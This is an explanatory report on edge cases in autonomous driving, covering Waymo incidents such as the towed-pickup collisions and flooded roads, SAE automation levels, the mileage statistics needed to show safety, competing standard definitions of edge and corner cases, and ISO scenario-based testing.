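# Edge cases in autonomous driving: what they are, how near misses warn of them, and how they are found before serious harm

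## Driving systems, their operating limits and the rarity of serious crashes

An edge case in autonomous driving is a rare, extreme or unfamiliar situation that a driving system may mishandle. In Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup straddled a traffic lane and the centre turn lane. A driverless Waymo robotaxi ran into it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo robotaxi hit the same pickup.

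The two collisions injured nobody and did little damage. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software predicted the pickup's movement wrongly because the pickup's orientation did not match that of the truck towing it. By 12 January 2024 every car in the fleet had a corrected version. But a badly towed pickup is not an obvious case to test, and the next unusual case might involve a pedestrian. Engineers want to find edge cases before they cause serious harm, and they hope that minor collisions and near misses will warn of them.

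### From sensor data to steering

The software in such a car repeats a cycle that takes a fraction of a second. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (March 2026) describes the traditional design, which it calls the modular pipeline. Four modules work in sequence. Perception uses the sensor data to detect and classify objects, identify where the car can drive, and estimate the position and speed of everything moving nearby. Prediction forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. Planning computes a trajectory (a path with its timing) that should take the car safely through the forecast traffic. Control converts the trajectory into commands to the steering, throttle and brakes.

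A mistake at one stage of this chain can cause mistakes at later stages. Waymo traced the Phoenix collisions to prediction, and a planner that works from a wrong forecast can choose a path that is blocked on the road. The modular design lets engineers trace a failure to one module and replace it. Its drawback, according to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), is that engineers may tune each module to its own target. For example, they might improve perception on a measure of detection that has little to do with planning a good path. In newer "end-to-end" systems, engineers train the stages together to improve the final driving.

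In the purest end-to-end design, a single neural network turns raw pixels into steering commands. Waymo (2026) rejects that design because people cannot easily see how such a network reaches a decision. Its cars use a separate validation layer to check every trajectory the main system proposes. That layer is also an AI system, so a sufficiently strange scene could in principle cause both to fail.

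Much of this software is machine learning. Engineers adjust a model until its outputs fit a large collection of examples, called the training data, instead of writing rules for tasks such as recognising a cyclist. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes large "teacher" models whose abilities the company transfers to smaller "student" models that can run in the car in real time. It also describes the use of simulated traffic for further training and testing. A situation unlike anything in the training data is called out of distribution. The model still produces an output in such a situation, but engineers have much less reason to trust it, and rare situations have the fewest examples to learn from.

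### Who is driving, and where

Whether a person is ready to catch an error depends on the level of automation. The usual scale, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by the engineering standards body SAE International, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but at both levels a human driver must supervise throughout. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems, so they count as driver assistance no matter how much of the steering they do.

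Vehicles at Level 3 and above have an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within set limits without a human driver supervising. A Level 3 system still needs somebody in the driver's seat who will take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't, so if something fails or conditions go beyond its limits, it must bring the car by itself to a stable stop, which SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. Waymo's robotaxis are Level 4, and "driverless operation" below means such cars running with no driver on board. A Level 5 system would handle every road and condition that a human driver can manage, but no vehicle has one yet.

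SAE International assigns automation levels by how the designers intend to divide driving between the person and the system, so a poor Level 4 system is still Level 4. When the software misreads an edge case, an attentive driver may rescue a Level 2 car, but a driverless car has nobody at the wheel to do so. Supervising a Level 2 car is monotonous, however, and the monotony wears down the driver's attention.

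A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is designed to work. SAE International gives the examples of a vehicle that may operate only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a lorry confined to daytime trips between a seaport and a distribution centre 30 miles away. A narrow ODD can exclude whole classes of problems, such as those caused by snow, but a car can still meet a badly towed pickup on a city street where it is supposed to work. The boundary of an ODD is also not always sharp. In another SAE International example, a system that requires clearly visible lane lines can handle a short stretch of faded paint by following its map or the vehicle in front, but must hand over control if the lines stay obscured.

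Engineers divide traffic within the ODD into scenarios, which are short stretches of traffic described by the road, the road users, the conditions and how they all change. Each measurable feature of a scenario, such as rain intensity, the sun's angle or a pedestrian's speed, is called a parameter. Parameters that are harmless on their own can cause trouble in combination. *Introducing edge cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021), a talk for a European workshop on automated driving, suggests building a hard case from elements such as a tight roundabout with a low sun, a slippery surface and a cyclist on a motorway. Specialists disagree about whether "edge case" should cover such combinations or only single extremes; this report uses it for both.

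### Help from a distance

A driverless car that cannot resolve a situation may be able to get remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The ADS still does all the driving. If the assistant steered or braked in real time, that would be remote driving, which the standard treats as a separate activity.

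This arrangement deals with some edge cases but has its own weaknesses, the simplest being that the assistant can be wrong. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent an assistant in Michigan a prompt about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. This account is from the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

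Requests can also arrive faster than people can answer them when many cars meet the same problem at once. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark traffic signals. The software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation, and a Waymo statement reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society attributes delays to a backlog of these requests. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* records at least three Waymo vehicles hindering emergency services that day, including one that held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

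### Crashes, minor incidents and near misses

Companies, regulators and researchers use "crash" for very different events. In this report, a crash is a collision that injures someone or damages something, and a serious crash is one that kills or badly injures someone. A minor incident does little or no harm. It may be a scrape or a traffic violation without contact, such as when the Austin car passed the bus. A near miss is an encounter in which road users narrowly avoid a collision, by a late manoeuvre or by luck. If a child had jumped clear of the Austin car, the event would have been both a minor incident and a near miss.

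The categories overlap at the least serious end because official crash records include many scrapes. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road safety body, reviewed the reports that driverless-car companies filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged were serious enough that an ordinary driver would probably have reported them to the police (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Waymo estimates on its safety data page that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. A large crash count can therefore include very few crashes that bear directly on the risk of death.

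### Why driving and counting is too slow

Human drivers cause so few deaths per kilometre that an ADS would have to be driven a very long way before counting deaths could show whether it is safe. Kalisvaart's figures for Germany in 2016 are 726 billion km driven and 3,206 deaths, or one death per 226 million km. An average German motorist drives about 0.7 million km in a lifetime, so this is one death in roughly 320 driving lifetimes.

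Suppose a new system has driven n km without a death. Its true death rate may still be above zero, since the record could be due to luck. If the rate is λ deaths per km and every kilometre carries the same small risk, the chance of no deaths in n km is (1 − λ)^n, which is almost exactly e^(−λn) for small λ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is only 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is 3/n. For the bound to match the German average of one death per 226 million km, the system must drive 3 × 226 million km, or about 680 million km, without a death. The same calculation gives much shorter distances for less serious harms.

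| Outcome (Germany, 2016) | Average distance per outcome | Distance without any such outcome that puts the 95% bound at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 226 million km | 680 million km |
| Severe injury | 11 million km | 32 million km |
| Slight injury | 2.2 million km | 6.6 million km |
| Material damage | 0.3 million km | 1 million km |

A system exactly as safe as the average German driver would usually fail this test, because it would have only a 5% chance of driving 680 million km without a death. If one death occurs, the upper bound on the death rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the required distance rises to more than a billion kilometres. Showing that the system is twice as safe as human drivers requires double these distances.

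The best-known version of the argument is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. It calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show that it matched the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The distance is shorter than the German one only because American roads were deadlier, so the human record was easier to match.

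Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20%, rather than only bound it. The precision depends on the number of deaths observed, and this level requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human death rate, that means driving 8.8 billion miles. The same hundred cars would need about 400 years to cover that distance, and 96 people would die before the measurement was complete. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not supply enough evidence before release.

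When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost the distance in their RAND calculation. But Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes in the areas where it operates.

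Counting crashes has worked for more common harms. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. IIHS's own comparison, over about 50 million driverless miles, found 81% fewer. The agreement is reassuring, even though both calculations rely on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied. But Waymo accumulated those miles by running a service among the public, so the evidence came after deployment. A good average also does not identify the situations in which the system will still fail. The Phoenix collisions barely change an injury rate, yet they exposed an error that the second car repeated within minutes.

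Software updates make the counting harder still. Waymo replaced its software across the fleet within weeks of the Phoenix collisions, so strictly speaking the miles driven before the update describe a system that no longer exists. If the count restarted with each release, a fleet covering five million miles a week would need more than a year on unchanged software to reach 275 million. Waymo instead pools mileage across releases, because dividing it would reduce statistical power, and assesses each new release by separate methods before putting it on the road. Pooling is reasonable for judging the service's overall effect, but using the pooled miles as evidence about the newest version assumes that an update that repairs one behaviour has not damaged another. A similar doubt applies to new territory, since the cities in Waymo's data have no appreciable snowfall and miles driven there provide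 little evidence about driving in snow.

So developers have to look for dangerous situations before deaths reveal them, and they disagree about how. Some would list the scenarios an ADS can meet within its ODD and test them before release. Others think no list will ever be complete, so they focus on watching for surprises on the road. A third group searches simulated traffic for the conditions that make a system fail. Companies with many vehicles expect to gather rare cases from their fleets and generate more artificially. They disagree largely about matters of fact: whether near misses predict serious crashes, whether companies reported minor incidents and acted on them, and whether fixing a known edge case stops it from happening again.

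## What counts as an edge case

Engineers define "edge case" in different ways. Some mean a condition at the extreme of its range, such as very heavy rain. Others mean a situation that the designers overlooked, or one that the training data hardly cover. The definition they choose determines which situations go on a test list, and whether anyone can recognise an edge case before a car meets it.

### Counting edges and corners

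The classical engineering meaning is geometric. If a scenario has two parameters, such as rain intensity and the height of the sun, and each has a lowest and a highest value, the possible combinations fill a square. A combination of maximum rain and an ordinary sun height lies on an edge, and one with both parameters at an extreme lies at a corner. *Views on definitions of edge cases* (2021), a set of slides from the European automated driving project ARCADE, describes a corner case as a problem that appears when several conditions are extreme at once, even though each is within its specified range.

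Corner cases, which combine two or more extremes, quickly outnumber edge cases as parameters are added. Suppose a scenario has ten parameters, each of which can be low, ordinary or high. There are 20 ways to put just one parameter at an extreme. In total, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations. Subtracting those 20 and the one with no extremes leaves 59,028 corner cases, including 180 with exactly two parameters at an extreme and 1,024 with all ten. A test team can run 20 scenarios on a track but not 59,028, although testers have methods for covering combinations without running them all.

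Most of these combinations are very unlikely. If each extreme occurs 1% of the time, independently of the other parameters, any particular pair occurs in one scenario in 10,000. But there are so many combinations that about one scenario in 60 contains at least two extremes. In real traffic, the parameters are not independent. Ice and a low sun are both common on winter mornings, so they coincide more often than they would if they were independent.

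Accident records also contain many combinations of factors that can make a traffic situation more dangerous, which researchers on the German project VVMethods call criticality phenomena. *VVMethods Approach for dealing with Edge Cases* (Neurohr, 2021) reports that about 55% of the urban accidents they analysed had between four and seven of these factors. One collision between a car and a pedestrian had 16, including rain, a slippery road, poor light, worn lane markings, dark clothing and a road user who ran a red light.

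These counts do not prove that the combinations caused the accidents. The factors include things as ordinary as an intersection, and uneventful traffic may also contain several of them. The accidents also involved human drivers. A contributor to *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (Kalisvaart, 2021), a board of comments from a European workshop, warned that scenarios that are critical for people might not be critical for automated vehicles, and vice versa.

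### Two standard vocabularies

In 2020, BSI, the British national standards body, changed the definition of an edge case in its vocabulary for automated vehicles. The entry history in BSI's *Edge case* (2022) shows that version 1.0, from January 2020, defined it as a scenario in which extreme or rare conditions challenge the system's capabilities. Version 2.0, from mid-2020, redefined it as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario". BSI kept that wording through version 5.0, published as *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), and withdrew that version in March 2025 after drafting a sixth.

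The new wording no longer mentions the system. Under version 1.0, a record downpour was an edge case only if it gave the car trouble. Under the later versions, it is an edge case even if the car drives through it perfectly, while a light haze that blinds the cameras is not, because light haze is common. Helpfully, two companies with different cars can now agree on which situations are edge cases.

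BSI changed its definition of a corner case at the same time. According to BSI's *Corner case* (2020), version 1.0 required two or more values that the system could handle separately but that together formed a rare and challenging condition. The later versions require only a rare but plausible combination of two or more values. It is unclear whether the values themselves must be rare, because the note attached to the edge case entry describes a corner case as a combination of *rare values*, whereas the corner case entry describes a *rare combination*. Moderate rain, a bend and dense traffic are all ordinary, so if they seldom occur together they fit the corner case entry but not the note.

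DIN SAE SPEC 91381, a 2019 specification of testing terms from the German standards body DIN and SAE International, is closer to BSI's first version. As quoted on Kalisvaart's board, it classes a scenario as an edge case if one or more parameters challenge the system, either by taking extreme values or just by being present. The second condition covers things that have no scale, such as a strange animal on a motorway. Because an edge case can involve more than one parameter, the number of parameters does not separate edge cases from corner cases. The difference is whether the system could have coped with each value by itself. A storm whose wind and snow are each too much for the car is an edge case for DIN and SAE, but a corner case under the later BSI wording.

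### Situations that need specific design attention

Kane, Black and Koopman (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, define an edge case without reference to parameters, as a rare situation that needs specific design attention before the system can deal with it reasonably and safely. They use "rare" in a relative sense, for a situation that occurs often enough to be a problem for a full-sized fleet but that the design process has not captured.

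An example from ARCADE shows why fleet size matters. Suppose Finland has eight hours of extremely difficult snowstorms a year, or about one hour in 1,100. A single motorist might avoid them by staying at home. But 1,000 robotaxis running day and night would spend 8,000 vehicle-hours a year in such storms, so their designers would have to plan for them.

Kane and colleagues also argue that not every corner case is an edge case. Their example is a road with ice, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. A designer should expect each of these conditions, so the scenario is a corner case. It is an edge case only if the combination is both infrequent and novel, meaning that it affects the system in a way that the individual conditions do not.

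Here is an example of how this can happen, with invented but realistic numbers. A car travelling at v = 10 m/s (36 km/h) takes half a second to react and covers 5 m in that time. Its braking distance is v²/(2μg), where μ is the grip of the tyres on the road and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². On a dry road, with μ = 0.7, it brakes in about 7 m, so it needs 12 m in all to stop. On ice, with μ = 0.1, it brakes in 51 m and needs 56 m. Its cameras normally detect a pedestrian at 80 m, but only at 30 m when they face a low sun.

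- **Ice, with a clear view:** the car needs 56 m and has 80 m, so it stops.
- **Low sun, on a dry road:** it needs 12 m and has 30 m, so it stops.
- **Ice and low sun, with an empty lane alongside:** it needs 56 m and has 30 m, so it cannot stop. But it can steer around the pedestrian. Moving 2 m sideways on ice takes about two seconds, or 20 m of travel, and the reaction time brings the total to 25 m.
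- **Ice, low sun and heavy traffic:** the next lane is full, so the car can neither stop nor swerve in time.

The car can handle each of the four conditions in the last case alone, and it can still avoid the danger when three occur together. A simple rule would make all four together safe as well: the car always drives slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. Here, it would slow to about 25 km/h and stop in 29 m. A car designed with that rule handles the combination without special work, so Kane and colleagues would not call the combination an edge case for that car. If the designers had instead set one speed limit for ice and another for glare, and 36 km/h satisfied both, the combination would expose a gap in the design.

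Whether a situation is an edge case depends on the system and the time, because it stops being one once engineers have identified and handled it. It also depends on the place. In *Coverage Driven Metrics* (2020), Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, tells of a test car that went to Australia and misjudged the distance to kangaroos because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. Hopping kangaroos are common there, but the designers had not allowed for them.

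A United Nations working group on testing automated vehicles used almost the same wording for its definition in a draft quoted on Kalisvaart's board. The draft separately defines a "critical scenario" as one in which the system must make an emergency manoeuvre to avoid or soften a collision, or react to a system failure. The distinction is useful because a child running into the road is a critical scenario no matter how well the designers have prepared for it.

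*A Systematic Approach Towards the Definition of the Terms Edge Case* (Vater, Sonntag and colleagues, 2023) extended the definition to new things that are not necessarily rare, such as electric scooters when they first appeared on the streets. It kept the geometric distinction between one parameter at its boundary and a combination of ordinary ones. This account comes from a survey, *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), which adopts the extended definition but reviews research on both kinds of case because other researchers so often use the two terms interchangeably. Rahmani and colleagues found no agreed threshold for "rare", and they doubt that a single number could suit every system and operational design domain (ODD).

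### Gaps in the training data

For machine learning, how often something appears in the data matters more than how often it happens on the road. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) defines corner cases as data that are infrequent or represent a critical situation, and that rarely or never appear in datasets. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman goes further and counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it looks to people. His examples include heavy parkas in summer, and high-visibility vests if the developers collected their data away from construction zones.

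Koopman illustrates the idea with data from dry and rainy days, which form two clusters of points. A flooded or frozen road lies far outside both clusters, so the model has no basis for a response. A damp road after the rain has stopped lies between the clusters. It looks ordinary to a driver, but a model with no examples of it may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. The geometric definition does not cover this kind of gap because no parameter is at an extreme.

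More data would help with both. It would help less with events that are part of normal driving but so rare that even a large sample misses them. Koopman compares this to studying lottery prizes from a million tickets, which will probably not include a jackpot winner. This observation is the starting point for the heavy-tail argument that there are too many such events for anyone to collect them all.

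The essay also makes the stronger claim that, unless its equipment is defective, an automated vehicle that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case, because it was under-trained for that situation. This is harder to accept, because a conventional part of the planning software may contain a programming error that makes the car fail in a situation that is common in the training data. Calling that situation an edge case would not explain the failure. Kane and colleagues avoid this problem by treating an edge case as whatever unexpectedly triggers a defect in the requirements, design or implementation.

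### Cases for perception and cases for planning

Researchers who work on cameras and image recognition usually say "corner case", even for a single oddity that BSI would class as an edge case. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts such cases into five levels, from those that should be easiest for a computer to detect to those that should be hardest.

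| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image is spoiled | A leaf on the windscreen; glare at the end of a tunnel |
| Domain | The surroundings differ from those in the training data | Heaps of snow in a city; driving on the left after crossing to Britain |
| Object | An unfamiliar thing appears | A bear in a residential street; a person with a walking frame |
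| Scene | Familiar things appear in an odd place or number | A fallen tree on the road; a demonstration |
| Scenario | The difficulty shows only over a sequence of images | A person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

Engineers need different remedies for different levels. A car may need only one image to detect a bear, but it has to follow several to see that another vehicle is cutting into its lane. Breitenstein and colleagues also list common events, such as a rush-hour traffic jam and overtaking a cyclist, and scenarios that are new to the system but harmless, such as joining a motorway for the first time. All the cases depart from what the researchers regard as normal traffic, but some pose little danger.

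Rahmani and colleagues likewise warn against treating "anomaly" as another word for edge case. A strange object far from the road is an anomaly, but it doesn't affect the driving. High speed, poor visibility and a sharp bend can be dangerous together even when each produces normal data.

They divide edge cases by which part of the driving system has difficulty. Perception-related cases arise in sensing and interpreting the surroundings, and trajectory-related cases arise in prediction, planning and control. *Coverage Driven Metrics* makes a similar division. An unprotected turn across traffic is mostly a problem of geometry and timing, while telling whether a yellow blob by the road is a person or a loose tarpaulin is a problem of recognition. Koopman argues that developers may need a separate measure of progress for each, because a system that has encountered every kind of turn may still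 not recognise the blob.

The towed pickup in Phoenix was a trajectory case, because Waymo traced the collisions to a wrong forecast of the pickup's movement. *Space, Time, and Interaction* (2022) divides unusual trajectories into 31 categories and uses them to filter recorded traffic and generate more examples.

### Flooding, yellow rainwear and a stop sign

Three examples show how far the definitions differ in practice.

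On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, drove slowly into floodwater that was too deep to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit. Nobody was hurt. The Next Web (2026) reports that Waymo filed a recall ten days later and tightened its weather limits while engineers worked on a permanent fix. The recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) describe a combination of flooding and road speed. On higher-speed roads, the car might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that was potentially too flooded to cross. Under the geometric definition, an edge case is one parameter at an extreme, which covers the deep water but not the road speed, because a 40 mph limit is ordinary. The documents also indicate that the software could detect the water and still decide wrongly, so more pictures of floods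 might not have been enough to fix the problem.

Flooding is not rare for a fleet, either. On 18 November 2026, several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*. Engineers had known about flooding for months but had not finished dealing with it. Kane and colleagues had given floods as an example of events that affect many vehicles in one area at once, so it is unsafe to treat each car's problems as independent.

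Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The developers had apparently not trained it in rain or in construction zones, where such clothing is common. Yellow is not an extreme value of any parameter, and a yellow coat on a wet day is not rare, so neither the geometric definition nor the later BSI wording covers the case. The DIN and SAE definition does, because the coat's presence challenges the system. Kane and colleagues' definition begins with "rare", which seems to exclude the case, but they also accept situations that look unremarkable to people and reveal a gap in the training data. Koopman later wrote a definition intended for examples like this one.

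In Koopman's third example, a person has a hand on a pole with a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". The training data surely contain people, poles and stop signs. The two cases differ in how these are related, which a list of separate parameters represents badly. A tester could add a parameter for whether a person is holding the sign, but only after realising that it mattered.

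Waymo had a real problem of this kind in November 2026, when it recalled its fleet of 4,488 vehicles because they might not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow an officer's instructions (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The car may recognise the officer and the traffic light correctly and still fail if it does not give the officer priority.

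| Definition | Flooded road | Yellow rainwear | Hand-held stop sign | When engineers can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Edge case | No | No | Before deployment |
| BSI, versions 2.0 to 5.0 | Edge case | No, where such clothing is common | Corner case at most | Before deployment |
| DIN SAE SPEC 91381 | Yes, if it challenges the system | Yes, if it challenges the system | Yes, if it challenges the system | Before deployment, for conditions they think to test |
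| Kane and colleagues | Yes, until the design handles it | Yes, if the design missed it | Yes, if the combination has a new effect | Mostly afterwards |
| Koopman | Yes, if the data lack it | Yes, if the data lack it | Yes, if the data lack the combination | Partly before deployment |

### What engineers can check before deployment

Under the BSI definition, engineers can use weather records and traffic counts to decide what is rare before any car has driven. They still have to choose a threshold for rarity, and the resulting list does not show which items will cause problems for a given car. To apply the DIN and SAE definition, they must also test the system in each condition, in a simulator or on a track. They can do this before deployment, but only for conditions somebody has thought of. The result can also depend on the sensor. According to ARCADE, an edge case for lidar, which measures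 distance with laser light, may not be one for radar.

Kane and colleagues' definition mostly works in hindsight. An engineer cannot list what the design process has failed to capture, because listing an item is the first step towards capturing it. Koopman's definition can be used after a mistake, which is taken to reveal a gap, or before release. For example, a developer can search the training data for people in yellow and find that there are too few. But the developer must first suspect that yellow matters, and there is no limit to the number of features they might count.

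Specialists divided along similar lines at a European workshop in 2021. Kalisvaart, Svanberg and colleagues (2021), in *Proceedings of workshop on Edge cases*, describe two main approaches. In one, engineers deduce possible edge cases from a comprehensive analysis. In the other, new edge cases are unforeseen by definition, so engineers have to find them by monitoring vehicles on the road. The dispute over methods is therefore partly about what "edge case" means, because a team can complete a list of rare parameter values but not a list of unforeseen situations.

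### "Edge case" as an excuse

Koopman complains that companies too often use "edge case" in public relations to deflect attention from an embarrassing incident, implying that a rare event matters little for safety. He objects that a rare event can still be severe, and that an event that could have hurt someone is a safety problem even if, by luck, it did not.

Waymo's closed-lane recall, filed together with the one on hand signals, shows that a company and its regulator can disagree about whether a problem is rare. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo said a car might enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it in unusual circumstances. Rivers reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called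 the incursions into construction zones "recurring" and barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

Both descriptions are defensible. If the fleet was covering about five million miles a week, it drove nearly 29 million miles in those 40 days, or one incident per 2.6 million miles. The rate on freeways was higher, because only some of those miles were on freeways. A human motorist would call such an event unusual, but the fleet had one every three or four days, in places where people were working on the road. Waymo also stopped freeway trips nationwide, even though the incidents were rare.

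Rarity still matters for deciding what to fix first. At the 2021 workshop, Benoit Vanholme of BMW proposed judging edge cases by exposure (how often cars meet the situation), severity (how bad the harm could be) and controllability (how easily someone can still avert it). Suppose cars meet one situation every million kilometres, and each encounter has a 1% chance of causing a serious injury. That makes one serious injury per 100 million km. They meet another every thousand kilometres, but each encounter has only a one in ten million chance of causing a serious injury, which makes one per 10 billion km. The first situation is a thousand times rarer but causes a hundred times as many serious injuries, so it should be fixed first. Its frequency and danger are hard to estimate, though, when the fleet has met it only once or twice.

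## The view that edge cases can be listed and tested in advance

Standards bodies and many test engineers begin with a list of dangerous situations. Their best argument is that they can write the list before the car puts anyone at risk. Outsiders can read it and point out what is missing. Companies can run the same tests and compare results, and each can repeat its old tests on new software. Driving on public roads allows none of this, because no two drives are alike and people are already at risk when something unexpected happens.

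The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) calls the approach repeatable, objective and evidence-based in ISO 34502, its standard on test scenarios for highways. Much of the analysis concerns the road rather than any particular car, so a regulator can reuse it for every system that operates on the same roads. Experts can also list situations that have never appeared in crash records or training data, an advantage Rahmani and colleagues stress in their survey.

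*Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024), from the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility (DGITM), proposes a modest use for such lists. A regulator would publish families of common scenarios. If a manufacturer's design did not account for one within its operational design domain (ODD), the regulator would have reason to suspect that the manufacturer had overlooked other foreseeable situations too.

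### When nothing is broken

Car makers have long had a standard, ISO 26262, for faults such as a failed sensor or a software bug. The Waymo cars that hit the towed pickup in Phoenix worked as designed, but the design was not good enough for that situation. ISO 21448 covers this kind of problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF (ISO, 2022).

The weakness may be in the specification, as when designers leave out an uncommon road sign and the car cannot process it. It may also be a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Either can stay harmless for years until a particular circumstance, called the triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. The weakness is the poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a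 vehicle. Someone gets hurt only if, say, a car behind is too close to stop in time. Engineers can therefore intervene at several points, for example by improving the classifier, limiting how hard the system may brake, or keeping the car off such roads.

To find triggering conditions, engineers first describe the ODD and then analyse hazards in two ways. They can start with the roads and consider what would make driving harder for any car, or start with the system and consider what its sensors and software could get wrong. ISO 34502 concentrates on the roads. It covers general physical limits, such as a sensor's field of view, but leaves the weaknesses of a particular machine-learning model to the analysis of the system. A team that analysed only the roads could easily miss a problem like the perception system's trouble with yellow clothing.

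Engineers then combine the risk factors they have found. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) explains that these factors fall into three groups, matching the driving software's perception, planning and control stages. Glare is a perception factor, a vehicle cutting in is a planning factor, and a slippery surface is a control factor. For planning on highways, the combinations reduce to 24 basic scenarios. Most involve two vehicles, and engineers can build more crowded scenarios from them. In all 24, everyone behaves reasonably, so a driver who misses an exit and reverses back to it is not included.

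### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) summarise these areas and the work each requires in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*.

| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: keep the evidence | Area 2: test, then fix or restrict |
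| **Unknown** | Area 4: no action needed | Area 3: search for these |

The badly towed pickup was in area 3 until the first collision. It then moved to area 2, and Waymo's software update was meant to move it to area 1.

Areas 2 and 3 need different evidence. According to *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the automotive standards body ASAM, developers must show that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and that the chance of meeting further unsafe ones is sufficiently low. They can test the known scenarios one by one, but for those the list leaves out they still have to drive and count hazards to get a statistical estimate. One of ISO's example targets is a set number of hours of endurance running without hazardous behaviour. By the 3/n rule used earlier for deaths, a developer needs about 30,000 hours without an unknown hazard to be 95% confident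 that such hazards arise less than once in 10,000 hours.

### From a sentence to a test

A scenario usually begins as a sentence, which engineers call a functional scenario. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) recommends plain language at this stage so that experts can write and discuss the scenarios. Engineers then turn the functional scenario into a logical scenario by giving each parameter a range, and into a concrete scenario by choosing one value from each range.

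Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, provide a worked case, in which a pedestrian or cyclist crosses in front of the car. They vary five parameters:

- the car's speed, from 20 to 50 km/h in 7 steps
- the other person's speed, from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s in 5 steps
- the angle of approach, from 30 to 100 degrees in 8 steps
- the initial distance, from 10 to 50 m in 9 steps
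- the moment of appearance, from 0 to 5 seconds in 6 steps

One sentence has become 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 concrete tests. A 30-second scenario took their simulator 20 to 25 seconds, so a single machine could run them all in about four days. A sixth parameter with ten values would raise that to about 40 days, and a seventh to more than a year. A team therefore has to choose which tests to run. ISO 34505 (ISO, 2025) covers this step, including how to prioritize high-risk or frequent scenarios.

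Several countries keep collections of scenarios for developers to draw on. DGITM describes Safety Pool, a British database owned by the University of Warwick, and about 50 functional scenarios that the US road safety regulator derived from the situations that typically precede crashes. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles includes a minimum set of about ten scenarios and requires others to be generated from accident data, driving experience and risk analysis.

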